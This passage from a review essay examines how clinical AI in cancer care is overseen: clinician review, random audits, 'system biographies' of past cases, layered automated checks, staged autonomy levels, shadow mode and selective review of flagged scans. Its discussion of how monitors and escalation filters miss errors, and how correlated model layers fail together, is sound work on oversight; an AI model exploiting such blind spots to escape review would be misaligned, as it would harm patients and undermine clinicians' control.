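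### Harms that a lone reviewer cannot see

Even a doctor with plenty of time and no fear of lawsuits sees only her own patients. *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2026), argues that AI can amplify existing inequities on a very large scale, and that a supposedly neutral single reviewer will not detect the harm. Its particular concern is intersectional harms, which fall on people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group.

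Simple arithmetic supports this view. A mammogram reader who examines 5,000 women a year would see about 50 cancers if one woman in a hundred had the disease. If a tenth of the women belonged to an ethnic minority, about five of those cancers would be in that group. If the software missed 30% of cancers in minority women but 10% in everyone else, it would miss one or two of the five each year, compared with one every two years at the ordinary rate. The reader could not distinguish that difference from bad luck. If the fault affected only the oldest fifth of the minority women, she would see just one cancer a year in the affected group.

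A screening service that pooled 200,000 mammograms would see about 200 cancers in the same minority group. The software would miss 60 of them, compared with 20 at the ordinary rate. The service could hardly overlook that difference if it recorded ethnicity and later found out which women had cancer.

Abulibdeh and colleagues also have concerns that pooling the numbers would not solve. They draw on feminist epistemology, which holds that people's social position affects what they notice and know. A dermatologist who learned to recognise melanoma mainly from pictures of pale skin might miss the same tumour on dark skin that the software missed, and her agreement with the software would then look like independent confirmation.

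They also point out that clinicians in many low- and middle-income countries care for very many patients with few diagnostic resources. Oversight that assumes a clinician is always available is unrealistic there and may increase the risk.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three changes. Clinicians would discuss an AI's suggestion as one opinion among several, which in cancer care might mean a tumour board debating it alongside its members' views. Communities would share in governance and have the authority to suspend harmful systems. Legal liability would move from clinicians towards the organisations that design and deploy the tools. The first change would still leave much to clinicians' judgement, while the other two would give power to people outside the consultation and require new institutions or changes in the law.

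### Price's case for depending less on clinicians

Price starts from access to care. AI could help people who have no specialist nearby, but he points out that an eye-disease tool loses this advantage if an ophthalmologist has to check every answer. The same would be true of a cervical-screening tool in a district without a pathologist, where allowing more time for review would not help because no one is there to do it.

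He divides the governance of medical AI into central and local layers. Regulators and national bodies test products and write standards, and hospitals check how a product performs on their own patients. Whatever the two layers leave undone falls to the treating doctor. Small or poorly funded hospitals often lack the staff for local checks, so they may depend the most on their doctors to notice a product's faults.

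Price expects clinicians to remain in the loop in many settings for the near future, and he wants hospitals to define their role. A doctor may be well placed to explain a result kindly to a patient but badly placed to check whether it is accurate. Price also wants hospitals to train clinicians and monitor how well they and the AI perform together.

In the longer term he wants the FDA and medical organisations to test AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, so that a product's approval does not assume an expert will correct its mistakes. Experts could then audit random samples of its work. Unlike reviews of every case, these audits would leave most cases unchecked. If a tool made 100 errors in 10,000 cases and auditors examined 500 at random, they would expect to find about five. That would give them a rough estimate of the error rate, but they could not help the other 95 patients unless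 they went on to look for similar cases.

Price's proposal therefore depends on good monitoring, which he acknowledges is lacking. In *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026), he writes that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that regular reporting does not cover problems such as worse performance on particular groups. Removing the clinician's check before better monitoring exists would leave patients with less protection than they have now. The proposal is easier to defend where patients would otherwise have no specialist care.

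### Whether better conditions of review would answer the critics

Those who think the treating clinician should oversee the AI can accept most of these criticisms and conclude that hospitals should improve the conditions of review. *Beyond Automation* says clinicians need time, authority, training, routes for escalating problems, audits and enough information to challenge the software. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* asks institutions to define who reviews AI-mediated decisions, when, with what information and power, and how they document the review, which is close to explicit oversight. The second radiology experiment suggests that a hospital could make it less risky for doctors to disagree with the AI by having them record an opinion before they see its result.

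Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen would accept this reply, since it is essentially their own. They want hospitals to build the four conditions into every stage of an AI system's use, from buying it to retiring it.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues could probably accept it only in part. Extra time and legal protection would help the endocrinologist, but she would still be protecting patients from faults in a product she did not design. Their complaint about responsibility would remain unless developers took on more of it. Radiologists also disagree about who should be responsible. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for an adverse outcome of AI, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

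The reply is insufficient for Abulibdeh and colleagues because a clinician cannot see a pattern across thousands of patients by spending more time with one, and because they want affected communities to have power of their own. Price would accept it as a short-term measure, and his proposals for defined roles and training resemble it. But he would reject it as a general solution because it does not help places without specialists.

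Better conditions for oversight also have drawbacks. *The Misguided Expectations of Human Overseers in AI in Healthcare* (2025), which draws on workshops and fieldwork in hospitals, argues that the obligation to keep up with digital training puts undue strain on physicians. If a hospital adds training and review without reducing other work, clinicians may learn more but have less time.

Even a well-supported reviewer may not improve the result. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites studies in which AI alone outperformed people who had access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks. It cautions that such tasks do not reflect the breadth of clinical practice, and that many of the participants had never used advanced generative AI. Training should help if they did worse because they did not know how to use the software, but more time and authority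 could lead to more mistakes if they were replacing the AI's good answers with their own. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to test doctors who have the training and time that the critics say clinics rarely provide.

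## The view that trust rests on organisational accountability

Clinicians depend every day on other people's judgements. A surgeon relies partly on a radiologist's measurement of the tumour to decide how much tissue to remove, and an oncologist relies partly on a pathologist's report to choose drugs. In *Holding AI to Account*, Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2023) argue that clinicians trust a judgement when whoever made it can justify it to colleagues and to the institution. In their view, most work on trustworthy AI leaves this out because it treats trust as a matter between one user and one system.

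If trust rests on organisational accountability, an explanation that satisfies one user is not enough. Suppose mammography software flags a faint distortion and highlights the part of the image that most affected its score. The highlight may persuade the radiologist who sees it, but it gives her little help if she also has to tell a surgeon why this patient needs another biopsy, or tell the screening director why recalls have risen since the department bought the software.

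Procter and colleagues want AI to be accountable to the organisation as well as to individual users. Software cannot be held to account for its output as a doctor can, because it cannot lose a licence or face colleagues. The hospital therefore has to equip its staff to justify relying on the software or refusing to.

### Formal, situated and natural accounts

The argument draws on ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that studies how people make their actions understandable to one another. In ethnomethodology, an account is whatever shows others what someone is doing and why it is reasonable. Procter and colleagues distinguish three kinds of account.

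A formal account is a record in the form an organisation requires. One example is the pathologist's report after breast cancer surgery, which gives the tumour's size and grade and its distance from the edge of the removed tissue. An oncologist who has never met the pathologist can act on the report, and an auditor can check it years later.

A situated account is an explanation that someone gives to particular people because the situation calls for it. Rouncefield, Procter and Tolmie (2022), in *Trust, Professional Vision and Diagnostic Work*, interviewed pathologists who were looking for various cancers. One of them described a case that often needs such an explanation. Surgeons seal blood vessels with a heated instrument, which shrivels the tissue at the edge of a specimen and darkens the cell nuclei. A junior pathologist might worry that the dark nuclei are cancer. A senior colleague can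 point to the burnt edge and explain that the heat darkened the nuclei, but would not bother telling another senior pathologist.

An action is a natural account of itself when a competent colleague can see what it is and why it makes sense without an explanation. For example, a pathologist scans a whole slide at low magnification, then zooms in on anything that looks odd. Another pathologist watching the screen would recognise a proper search, but would probably ask why if someone went straight to high magnification in one corner and stopped there.

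One piece of work can involve more than one kind of accountability. A pathologist writes brief reports on easy cases, but for a difficult one may record which features counted for and against cancer, that several colleagues looked at the slide, and how certain the conclusion is. The report is a formal account, and the pathologist also adjusts its detail to the doubts readers are likely to have.

AI tools mostly supply something like a formal account, such as a score or an outline, and leave out the rest. Another pathologist told Rouncefield and colleagues that he approaches each slide with a set of questions that depend on the specimen type and the patient's history. One of the first is whether the sample is adequate. If software returns "no cancer, 97%", a colleague cannot tell from the figure whether the biopsy contained enough tissue to support any answer.

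### Three studies of clinicians at work

Procter and colleagues base their argument on three ethnographic studies, in which researchers spent time in workplaces and recorded what people did and said. The method suits this subject because questionnaires seldom capture the habits people take for granted. It does not measure how many cancers are found.

In one study, two radiologists read mammograms and annotated a shared form. The study was part of a programme on what NHS breast screening would need from computer-based detection aids. For that programme, Hartswood, Procter and colleagues (2002) observed readers at work in different centres, as reported in *Performance management in breast screening*. The annotations gave the other reader more information than a verdict alone. If the first reader notes an old surgical scar beside a distortion, for example, the second knows that she saw the distortion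 and why she dismissed it. He can then disagree with a specific reason instead of wondering whether she missed it. Hartswood and colleagues found that readers had developed ways of working together that helped keep their performance within acceptable levels.

The drawback of this openness is that a second reader who sees the first reader's opinion may follow it. Suppose each reader misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and their misses are independent. Together they would miss only one. But if the second reader accepted half of the first reader's "normal" verdicts without a proper look, five of the first reader's ten missed cancers would go undetected. The second reader would also miss about one in ten of the other five, so the pair would miss five or six in total. English screening services can hide the first opinion for this reason, though they then lose some of the information in the annotations.

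Procter and colleagues use another study, which observed breast cancer team meetings, to show that participants made themselves accountable both to one another and to their organisations. In such a meeting, a radiologist presents a scan to the surgeon who will rely on it to operate. If the tumour appears to be 15 mm on the scan but 30 mm on examination, the surgeon can ask the radiologist to explain the difference before the team chooses an operation. The plan must also be defensible as the hospital's decision, because staff who did not attend will carry out parts of it.

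When a recommendation at a cancer team meeting comes from an AI rather than a specialist, the person presenting it may be able to answer questions only with what the screen shows. This problem is starting to arise in practice. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) describes how members of Hull's breast cancer team held simulated discussions of de-identified cases to help test an AI system for these meetings.

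The remaining study, *‘Repairing’ the Machine* (Hartswood, Procter and colleagues, 2003), took place inside a clinical trial of a mammography decision aid. The aid was an early form of computer-aided detection, software that places marks, or prompts, on areas that might be cancer. The title comes from "repair", the sociological term for fixing a misunderstanding in conversation. In the trial, the radiologists had to do all the repair themselves by making sense of the prompts. For example, a prompt over a calcified artery looks absurd until the radiologist realises that the software reacts to small bright specks. She can then dismiss it for a reason that a colleague would accept.

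Their 2003 paper also criticises conventional clinical trials for missing the social and collaborative side of medical work. A trial can compare readers' decisions with and without prompts, but it may not show how a department learns which prompts to ignore. Observation also has limits, since watching a radiologist explain away a prompt does not reveal whether she was right. Some of the same researchers were part of the wider team behind *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005), which combined ethnography with statistical and experimental work.

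These studies give good reason to think that clinicians' trust in one another involves constant justification, which mostly goes unremarked. They give weaker support for the claim about AI, because only the trial involved a computer aid, and showing that people lack an account of a machine's output does not show that they would trust the machine if they had one.

### The system biography

When a radiologist works out why the software marks arteries, her colleagues benefit only if she tells them. Procter and colleagues propose keeping such knowledge in a "system biography", a searchable record of the AI's past cases, with the true outcomes and the users' responses. Staff could learn from it how the software behaves, much as they learn over the years that one colleague measures tumours generously and another is especially good with dense breasts.

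This differs from the evidence that usually comes with a product. A manufacturer's validation study might report that a tool is 92% accurate overall, but a tumour board cannot tell from that figure how the tool performs on the patient under discussion. The logs that the EU AI Act will require may also omit users' responses, and the six-month minimum for keeping the logs is too short to cover many cancer outcomes.

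Consider an invented case. A woman has lobular breast cancer, a less common type that often grows in thin strands and is hard to measure on a scan. She also has a breast implant. The AI measures the tumour at 22 mm on her magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan, and the surgeon proposes to remove only the tumour and a rim of healthy tissue. The radiologist is uneasy, and the board searches the system biography for earlier patients whose tumours a pathologist measured after surgery. It finds 400:

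| Earlier patients | Number | Tumour over 10 mm longer than the AI measured |
|---|---|---|
| Other types of breast cancer | 360 | 18 (5%) |
| Lobular cancer | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| Lobular cancer with an implant (included in the 40) | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The error rate is 7.5% overall (30 in 400) but 30% for lobular cancer (12 in 40). Forty patients is a small group, but the true rate for lobular cancer still probably lies between about 18% and 45%. The board can use the users' responses to decide where to look. In nine of the 12 lobular cases with a large error, the radiologist had lengthened the measurement by hand before surgery, usually with a note about faint strands beyond the AI's outline.

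The radiologist goes back to the scan, finds a strand and measures 36 mm. The board orders a biopsy at the strand's far end before choosing the operation, and records the reason in the minutes. If the surgeon later asks why the patient had to wait another week, the radiologist can point to the earlier cases as well as the image. Once the pathologist has measured the removed tumour, the result is added to the biography as case 401.

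The last row of the table records one error in three patients with implants. That is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 6% to 79%, so the biography gives a board almost no information about implants. A board would most like precedents for unusual cases, but those are the cases with the fewest. Hospitals could pool their records, but their scanners and patients differ, and a board may need to know about those differences.

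The notes would also have to make sense to people who did not write them. *Problems of data mobility and reuse in the provision of computer-based training* (Hartswood, Procter and colleagues, 2012) describes difficulties in turning an archive of breast screening images and case notes into training tools. A note such as "as before, happy" may be clear to a radiologist working alongside the writer but useless to a tumour board five years later.

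### A partial test in radiotherapy

The system biography is a proposal, but a hospital system with five sites in North America has tried something close to one part of it. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of software that drafts radiotherapy dose plans. The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, eight administrators and seven dosimetrists, the specialists who design dose plans. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which they asked people to think aloud as they worked.

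Planning became 15% faster. But after a few months, some participants said they accepted plans without knowing why the AI had suggested them. One dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. When staff asked for better explanations, the researchers added a display beside the AI's plan that showed who had done what to earlier plans, when and why.

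Participants said the display helped them judge when not to rely on the AI. Colleagues' notes included facts missing from the AI's data, such as a patient's visa restrictions, which can affect how long a course of treatment can be. Staff also said that seeing respected colleagues override the AI made them less inclined to approve its plans automatically. One oncologist said that in one month his team caught 23 breaches of dose limits that the AI had missed.

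This gives some support to the view that colleagues' reasons can help to calibrate trust. But participants reported the benefits themselves, there was no comparison group, and the display did not record true outcomes. A physicist could see that a colleague had rejected a plan, but not whether that plan would have been worse for the patient.

The arrangement also separated accountability to colleagues from accountability to the institution. The researchers kept the log from managers and out of performance measures, and let clinicians mask their names. These safeguards probably made honest notes more likely, but they also left the hospital without information it would need to supervise the software.

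Staff did share the log when it helped them. The team that caught the 23 breaches used its records to prevent a cut in staff, and a dosimetrist said each documented rejection of the AI helped prove her job was necessary. The breaches may have been real, but people who fear replacement have a motive to record the AI's failures more carefully than its successes, and a manufacturer that kept the record would have the opposite motive. A fair system biography would need rules requiring cases to be included regardless of who looks good in them.

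### The age of the fieldwork

The papers on mammogram reading and the decision aid appeared in 2002 and 2003, long before current AI. Procter and colleagues answer that accountability practices outlast particular tools. Radiologists still have to justify their readings when they use a screen, just as they did when they used film and a light box.

The later interviews with pathologists support this reply. The pathologists worked with digital slides and were considering AI tools, but still expected anyone who contested a diagnosis to give professional reasons. Participants in the radiotherapy study likewise wanted to know what their colleagues had done with the software's plans. One oncologist said that when his team disagreed with the AI, they took those cases to tumour boards to learn where the software was weak.

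The way people examine a machine's output may be less durable. A physicist in the radiotherapy study said that older AI was clunky and kept people thinking, whereas the new software was so smooth that it was easy to rely on it too much. The radiologists in the mammography trial had to puzzle over prompts that were often plainly odd. If a tool's output nearly always looks right, its users have fewer chances to learn how it tends to behave, and their notes may contain less to preserve in a system biography.

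Language models create a further difficulty because they can generate a fluent reason for a wrong recommendation as easily as for a right one. Among colleagues, a good reason usually shows that the speaker has examined the case and will stand by the conclusion. A tumour board that accepted a model's text as it would a pathologist's explanation would be relying on an assurance that the text does not provide.

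Software updates also weaken the comparison with a colleague. A radiologist's habits change gradually, but an update can change the software's behaviour in every hospital overnight. In the invented example, if the manufacturer had released a new version after the first 370 patients, only the last 30 would be evidence about the current version, and perhaps three of them would have lobular cancer. The board would have to decide whether the older cases still counted. A biography therefore needs to record which version was used in each case.

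### Whether a justifiable decision is an accurate one

A system biography could improve accuracy by revealing faults that no single clinician would see, such as a tool that misses more cancers in one group of patients. But people can agree on a well-documented decision that turns out to be wrong. If a board learns that the software was right in 98 of the last 100 similar cases, members who disagree with it will need a much stronger argument than those who agree. The board may then end its discussion too early in one of the rare cases where the software is wrong.

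The true outcome is often uncertain too. A pathologist can measure a tumour after surgery, but nobody takes a biopsy from a woman whose mammogram both the AI and the reader judged normal. Suppose ten such women have cancer and three develop symptoms within a year. A search at that point would find three missed cancers, and most of the others might not appear until the next screening round, three years after the first. The software's biography would make it look safer than it was, especially when it was new.

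Users' responses are just as hard to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked more than 100,000 scans read by nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. The drop could reflect either well-founded reliance or less careful checking. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. A record that a user rejected the AI's finding therefore means little unless the reader also knows how often that user rejects its findings.

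Even follow-up scans did not settle whether the radiologist or the AI had been right. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days. The original diagnosis may have been mistaken, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

A permanent record could also change the behaviour it documents. A searchable history of overrides could add to the legal risk of disagreeing with the AI, so clinicians may agree with it more often, or write notes to protect themselves rather than to inform their colleagues. Masking names would reduce this pressure but make it harder to question the person who made the decision.

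Finally, colleagues and managers may accept a justification that would not satisfy the patient. A hospital cannot show her other patients' records, but it could publish how often the software was wrong for each type of cancer and have a committee that includes patients decide when the error rate is too high. Without measures like these, a system biography would make the AI accountable only inside the hospital, and people outside would have to rely on the hospital's assurances.

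## The view that oversight must be built into software and workflow

A system biography helps a tumour board only if someone thinks to search it. Supporters of a more technical view want software and workflow to send doubtful outputs to a person automatically, and to hold them back until that person has dealt with them. They regard trustworthiness as a property of the software and workflow around an AI model, so the same model could be safe in one hospital and dangerous in another. For example, a tool that misreads one pathology report in fifty does little harm if a program checks every reading against the laboratory's own entry, but it could do serious harm if its readings go straight into chemotherapy orders.

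Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, argue that a model can sound professional and do well in tests without being safe to use. They want hospitals to treat clinical AI like a measuring instrument. A hospital that buys a blood-pressure monitor knows the range over which it works and calibrates it against a standard on a schedule.

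### Four layers of checks

Their design has four layers. The carboplatin order discussed earlier, in which an AI used an old blood test and set the dose 64% too high, can show what each might do.

A core of fixed rules sits at the bottom and always gives the same answer for the same data. It could calculate the dose with the Calvert formula and reject any blood test more than a week old. Developers can trace every rule and record why they changed it. But the core covers only situations for which someone has written a rule.

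An AI assistant sits above the core and checks its result against the patient's circumstances. It combines stable facts, such as diagnoses and allergies, with recent events. If the patient wrote last night that she had been vomiting for three days, she may be dehydrated, and her kidneys may be working less well than a five-day-old test suggests. The assistant would flag the message without changing the dose. Zabolotnii and colleagues would give the assistant a short, current summary instead of the whole record, because years of old notes could bury the message about vomiting.

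The next layer passes difficult cases to stronger models. Cheap models sort documents by topic, mid-range models look for discrepancies, and the most capable models examine only ambiguous or risky cases. This saves money and spares doctors many false alarms. Suppose a mid-range model flags 100 orders, 10 of which contain real errors. If a stronger model dismisses 70 of the false alarms, people have only 30 orders to check. If it also wrongly dismisses two of the real errors, they check 28 orders, eight of which contain errors. The share of orders with real errors has still risen from 10% to about 29%, so reviewers may not suspect that the model dismissed two orders that would give patients the wrong dose.

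People are the last layer, and they review whatever remains high-risk or unresolved. Zabolotnii and colleagues call this selective verification, which means concentrating checks where an error would do the most harm or where the rules are weak. For example, a pharmacist should spend more time checking a carboplatin dose than the wording of an appointment letter.

They also propose 16 measures of how well the layers work, including:

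- **Escalation precision**, the share of escalated cases that really needed a higher layer.
- **Override rate**, the share of AI outputs that human reviewers change.
- **Calibration error**, the gap between the AI's stated confidence and its accuracy. If it claims 95% confidence in 200 outputs and 170 are correct, the gap is 10 percentage points.
- **Autonomy boundary compliance**, the share of the AI's actions that stay within what the hospital allows.

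They set no acceptable values for these measures. None of the 16 directly counts the dangerous cases that no layer escalated, so the two lost orders in the example would not lower escalation precision. They recommend calibration tests on reference cases with known answers, which could reveal such losses if the hospital included enough difficult cases.

### Three levels of staged autonomy

Staged autonomy means widening what an AI may do only as evidence of its reliability accumulates. Zabolotnii and colleagues describe three levels, which a service that handles messages from chemotherapy patients could apply as follows:

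| Level | What the AI may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring and alerting | Notice problems and flag them | It alerts a nurse to a message that mentions fever. |
| 2. Validated recommendation support | Suggest, prioritise and draft, while people review every output | It drafts a reply, and the nurse edits and sends it. |
| 3. Limited direct participation | Act in narrowly defined cases under continued supervision | It answers questions about sore skin itself but passes every mention of fever to a nurse. |

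In the move from level 2 to level 3, the nurse stops reviewing every output ("in the loop") and instead monitors the system and intervenes when needed ("on the loop"). Selective verification saves most of its time at this step, because people at level 2 still look at everything.

Zabolotnii and colleagues require confirmed reliability for level 2 and convincing evidence of safe, stable behaviour for level 3, but leave hospitals to decide how much evidence is enough. A statistical rule of thumb is that if a tool makes no errors in *n* independent cases, its true error rate is probably below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To show that the AI overlooks fewer than one fever message in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 fever messages without a miss. If one message in 50 mentions fever, it would have to check about 150,000 messages. The hospital could collect old fever messages to speed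 this up, although patients may describe fever differently in future.

The hospital must also score the AI's drafts before nurses correct them, since otherwise the scores would reflect the nurses' corrections too. A low override rate is poor evidence for giving the AI more autonomy, because nurses may send drafts without reading them. Independent reviewers could assess a random sample of drafts without knowing what the nurses did with them.

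Moving a tool down a level should take much less evidence than moving it up, because a patient could die if a faulty tool is wrongly left at level 3, while wrongly returning a sound one to level 2 takes up nurses' time. One overlooked fever could justify an immediate return to level 2 while the hospital investigates. Other good reasons would be a rising override rate, worse results on the reference cases, a different mix of patients or a shortage of reviewers. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) would give named people the power to pause a tool and require a new audit after any important software update.

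### A Polish design for large cancer centres

Dąbkowski, Wawrzuta and colleagues (2025) apply similar ideas to a whole hospital in *A Proposed Reference Model for the Deployment of an Integrated AI System*. The group includes researchers from Poland's national oncology institute, the University of Warmia and Mazury and the Polish Academy of Sciences. Their design draws on about a year of preparatory work on OnkoBot, a planned family of AI tools for patients, clinicians and managers. The project charter, *Propozycja Karty Projektu OnkoBot* (2025), was still a draft awaiting acceptance by the institute and the university that October.

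The basic safeguard in this view is to separate the AI that clinicians use from the AI that developers are changing. The clinical system's model, instructions and store of medical knowledge stay fixed while developers train and test new versions elsewhere. The hospital could therefore trace every entry in a system biography to a known version.

Suppose an oncologist asks whether a patient's tumour mutation makes her suitable for a certain drug. One program, the Clinical Interaction Agent, divides the question among specialised AI agents and assembles their answer. Another, OnkoTrust, checks that each statement has a source, looks for contradictions and applies the hospital's rules, which could include sending every suggestion to use a drug for an unapproved purpose to a person. A set of statistical checks, QUANT Services, estimates how confident the system should be, compares the advice with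 what is usual for similar patients and flags missing data. The oncologist sees the answer only after these checks.

The design specifies five triggers for human review and what the log must keep each time:

| Trigger | Record |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence is below a set threshold | The evidence it used and its unedited output |
| The AI's answer conflicts with a guideline that it retrieved | A report of the conflict and the source passages |
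| The case contains a danger sign, such as life-threatening toxicity | A full trace of the safety rule involved |
| A clinician disagrees with the AI or overrides it | The clinician's reasons and identity |
| The input is damaged or incomplete, such as a pathology report with missing fields | A data-quality warning and a list of the missing fields |

The old blood test might not activate any of these triggers, because the result is complete and genuine, the guideline formula is correct, and a model could be very confident in the answer. The hospital would need a specific rule about the age of blood tests, and someone would have to think of it beforehand.

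The audit trail is append-only, so staff and software can add entries but cannot rewrite earlier ones. An offline program, the Quality Audit Agent, searches the logs for signs of declining performance. Unlike the radiotherapy log described earlier, the trail identifies every clinician who overrides the AI.

Dąbkowski and colleagues always hold a qualified clinician, such as the treating oncologist, accountable for the final decision. In their view, the AI and its operators can be responsible for generating advice but never accountable for what happens to the patient. This does not answer Toro-Tobon and colleagues' complaint about doctors' responsibility.

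### Phases, gates and shadow mode

A tool goes through five phases: preparation, prototype, pilot, integration into routine work and long-term operation. The pilot is the first phase that involves real care, and human review is mandatory in it. Each phase ends at a gate, where the hospital reviews safety, quality, connections with other systems and governance before deciding whether to continue. Dąbkowski and colleagues give examples of the thresholds a gate might use:

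- More than 85% of responses from heads of department are positive.
- Everyone who reviews AI outputs has completed safety training.
- In drills, clinicians take less than five minutes on average to acknowledge high-risk alerts.
- In tests with planted errors, staff uncritically accept fewer than 15% of them.
- Every AI-assisted decision in the pilot has a complete log.

The planted errors are the most useful test because they show what reviewers do, whereas the survey of department heads mainly measures enthusiasm. But the test needs to be large. If staff accepted two of 20 planted errors, the hospital would record an acceptance rate of 10% and pass the gate, although the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%. Staff who know they are being tested may also be more careful than they would be on a busy afternoon.

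Before a new version replaces the current one, it runs in "shadow mode". It processes the same cases, and the hospital logs its answers but hides them from clinicians. Experts then review its reasoning on difficult cases without knowing which version produced it, other testers try to make the new version fail, and a governance body signs off on the release. The hospital keeps the old version in case it has to switch back. Shadow mode can reveal bad advice before it reaches a patient, but it cannot show whether clinicians would have noticed it.

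Smaller hospitals could share expert reviewers with other centres, but they could not drop the gates or the logs. A hospital without enough reviewers could not increase automation. This is a strict condition, since a shortage of staff is a common reason for wanting automation.

### Which mammograms people should review

Both designs send only some outputs to people, which reduces the number they must review but can leave errors unseen. In a hypothetical screening example, an AI with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity reads 10,000 mammograms, 60 of which show cancer. It flags 54 of the cancers and 994 of the 9,940 scans without cancer, for a total of 1,048. If people review only the flagged scans, they have 8,952 fewer to read, but they don't see the six cancers the AI missed.

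Suppose that readers recognise 90% of the cancers in whatever scans they review:

| What people review | Scans | Cancers among them | Cancers that readers recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scan | 10,000 | 60 | 54 |
| Flagged scans only | 1,048 | 54 | About 49 |
| Flagged scans and a random 5% of the others | 1,496 | About 54 | About 49 |

Reviewing only flagged scans cuts the reading by almost 90%. It also makes the work less monotonous, since about one in 19 of the scans reviewed shows cancer instead of one in 167. But the AI fails to flag six cancers, and readers wrongly dismiss about five of those it does flag. EDITH's sorting arm, by contrast, keeps at least one human reader for every mammogram.

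The random sample of 448 unflagged scans contains an average of 0.3 cancers missed by the AI, and about three times in four it contains none. Like Price's random audits, the sample is mainly useful for estimating how many errors the AI makes, but one batch is too small even for that. If the AI got worse and missed 30 of the 60 cancers, the sample would still contain none of them about one time in five.

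A larger service would learn more from sampling. If it screened 200,000 women a year at the same rates, 120 cancers would go unflagged, and its 5% sample would contain about six of them. Even if readers recognised all six, the result would be consistent with about 44 to 260 missed cancers across the whole service. Sampling on this scale could expose a serious failure but would be slow to detect a modest decline.

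Cervical screening programmes faced this choice long before current AI. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh programme, describes how laboratories rechecked smears that the first screener had passed as negative. Experts recommended rechecking all of these smears for 60 seconds each rather than 10% of them at normal speed, on evidence that the quick check was as sensitive in preventing missed disease. At least two laboratories mixed in slides known to be positive to test whether the check worked. The same approach would suit mammograms only if a quick check took much less time than an ordinary reading.

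In 1998, the FDA approved a device called AutoPap that could pass negative Pap smears without human review, according to *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep® Pap test screening*.

A second reading can also miss what the first missed, so rechecking a sample with a different test gives a better estimate. In a German study, *Inclusion of HPV testing in routine cervical cancer screening*, doctors invited a random 5% of women with two negative screening tests for colposcopy, a magnified examination of the cervix. Cancer registries can also be used to find missed cases. Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023), in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, matched Polish screening records with the national cancer registry to find negative smears taken in the 42 months before a diagnosis. They mixed each one with two other slides, and three experienced pathologists independently reassessed all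 the slides. A registry can reveal missed cancers that a random sample did not include, but only after the women have become ill.

### Proposals without outcome data

Neither design has been shown to help patients. Zabolotnii and colleagues present their measures as a framework for others to validate, and Dąbkowski and colleagues report no clinical study or deployment. Supporters can reply that staged introduction is a sensible way to collect the missing evidence, because a tool can start in shadow mode or at level 1, where it can do little harm. This justifies a cautious trial but not a claim to patients that the architecture makes their care safer.

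The four-layer design comes from researchers who are also affiliated with healthPrecision, a New York company. A company that develops clinical AI stands to gain if hospitals come to see less human review as good design. The Polish group, which comes largely from public institutions, had already proposed many of the same safeguards, so the basic idea does not depend on one company's interests. But the Polish group is itself planning OnkoBot, and neither paper is an independent evaluation.

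### Errors that the filter does not catch

A more basic objection is that selective review makes the filter's own mistakes hard to see. People learn about false alarms every day because they have to deal with them, but an error the filter misses looks the same as a correct output.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tested and then audited a layered check on a language model's answers to 160 questions about European heart guidelines. A cheaper model checked each claim against passages from the guidelines, and the first model rewrote the claims that failed. Different search settings and repeated runs produced 1,920 final answers.

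The researchers examined all 606 claims that the checker initially rejected and found that only 284 (47%) were real errors. The system made some of the correct claims wrong by rewriting them, and rewriting introduced 35% of the real errors that the checker still flagged in final answers. Only 1.7% of final answers contained a real error that the checker flagged.

That figure leaves out errors that the checker accepted. To estimate those, a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the software's verdicts. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong. This implies about 450 errors among the 14,274 accepted, more than the 284 that the checker had caught, although the plausible range runs from 95 to 963.

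The study also suggests how to choose a better sample. A stronger model disagreed with 11 of 300 accepted claims, and the doctor judged three of those 11 wrong, compared with two of 89 claims chosen at random from the rest. A screening service could have a second AI read the unflagged mammograms, then send people the scans on which the two systems disagree. People would still need to check a random sample of the other unflagged scans to find cancers that both systems had missed. These results come from cardiology questions and a single medical reviewer, so the rates may not apply to cancer care.

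### Layers that fail together

Another AI layer adds protection only if it catches errors that the previous one missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. A hospital that escalates cases to a stronger model may therefore get the same wrong answer again.

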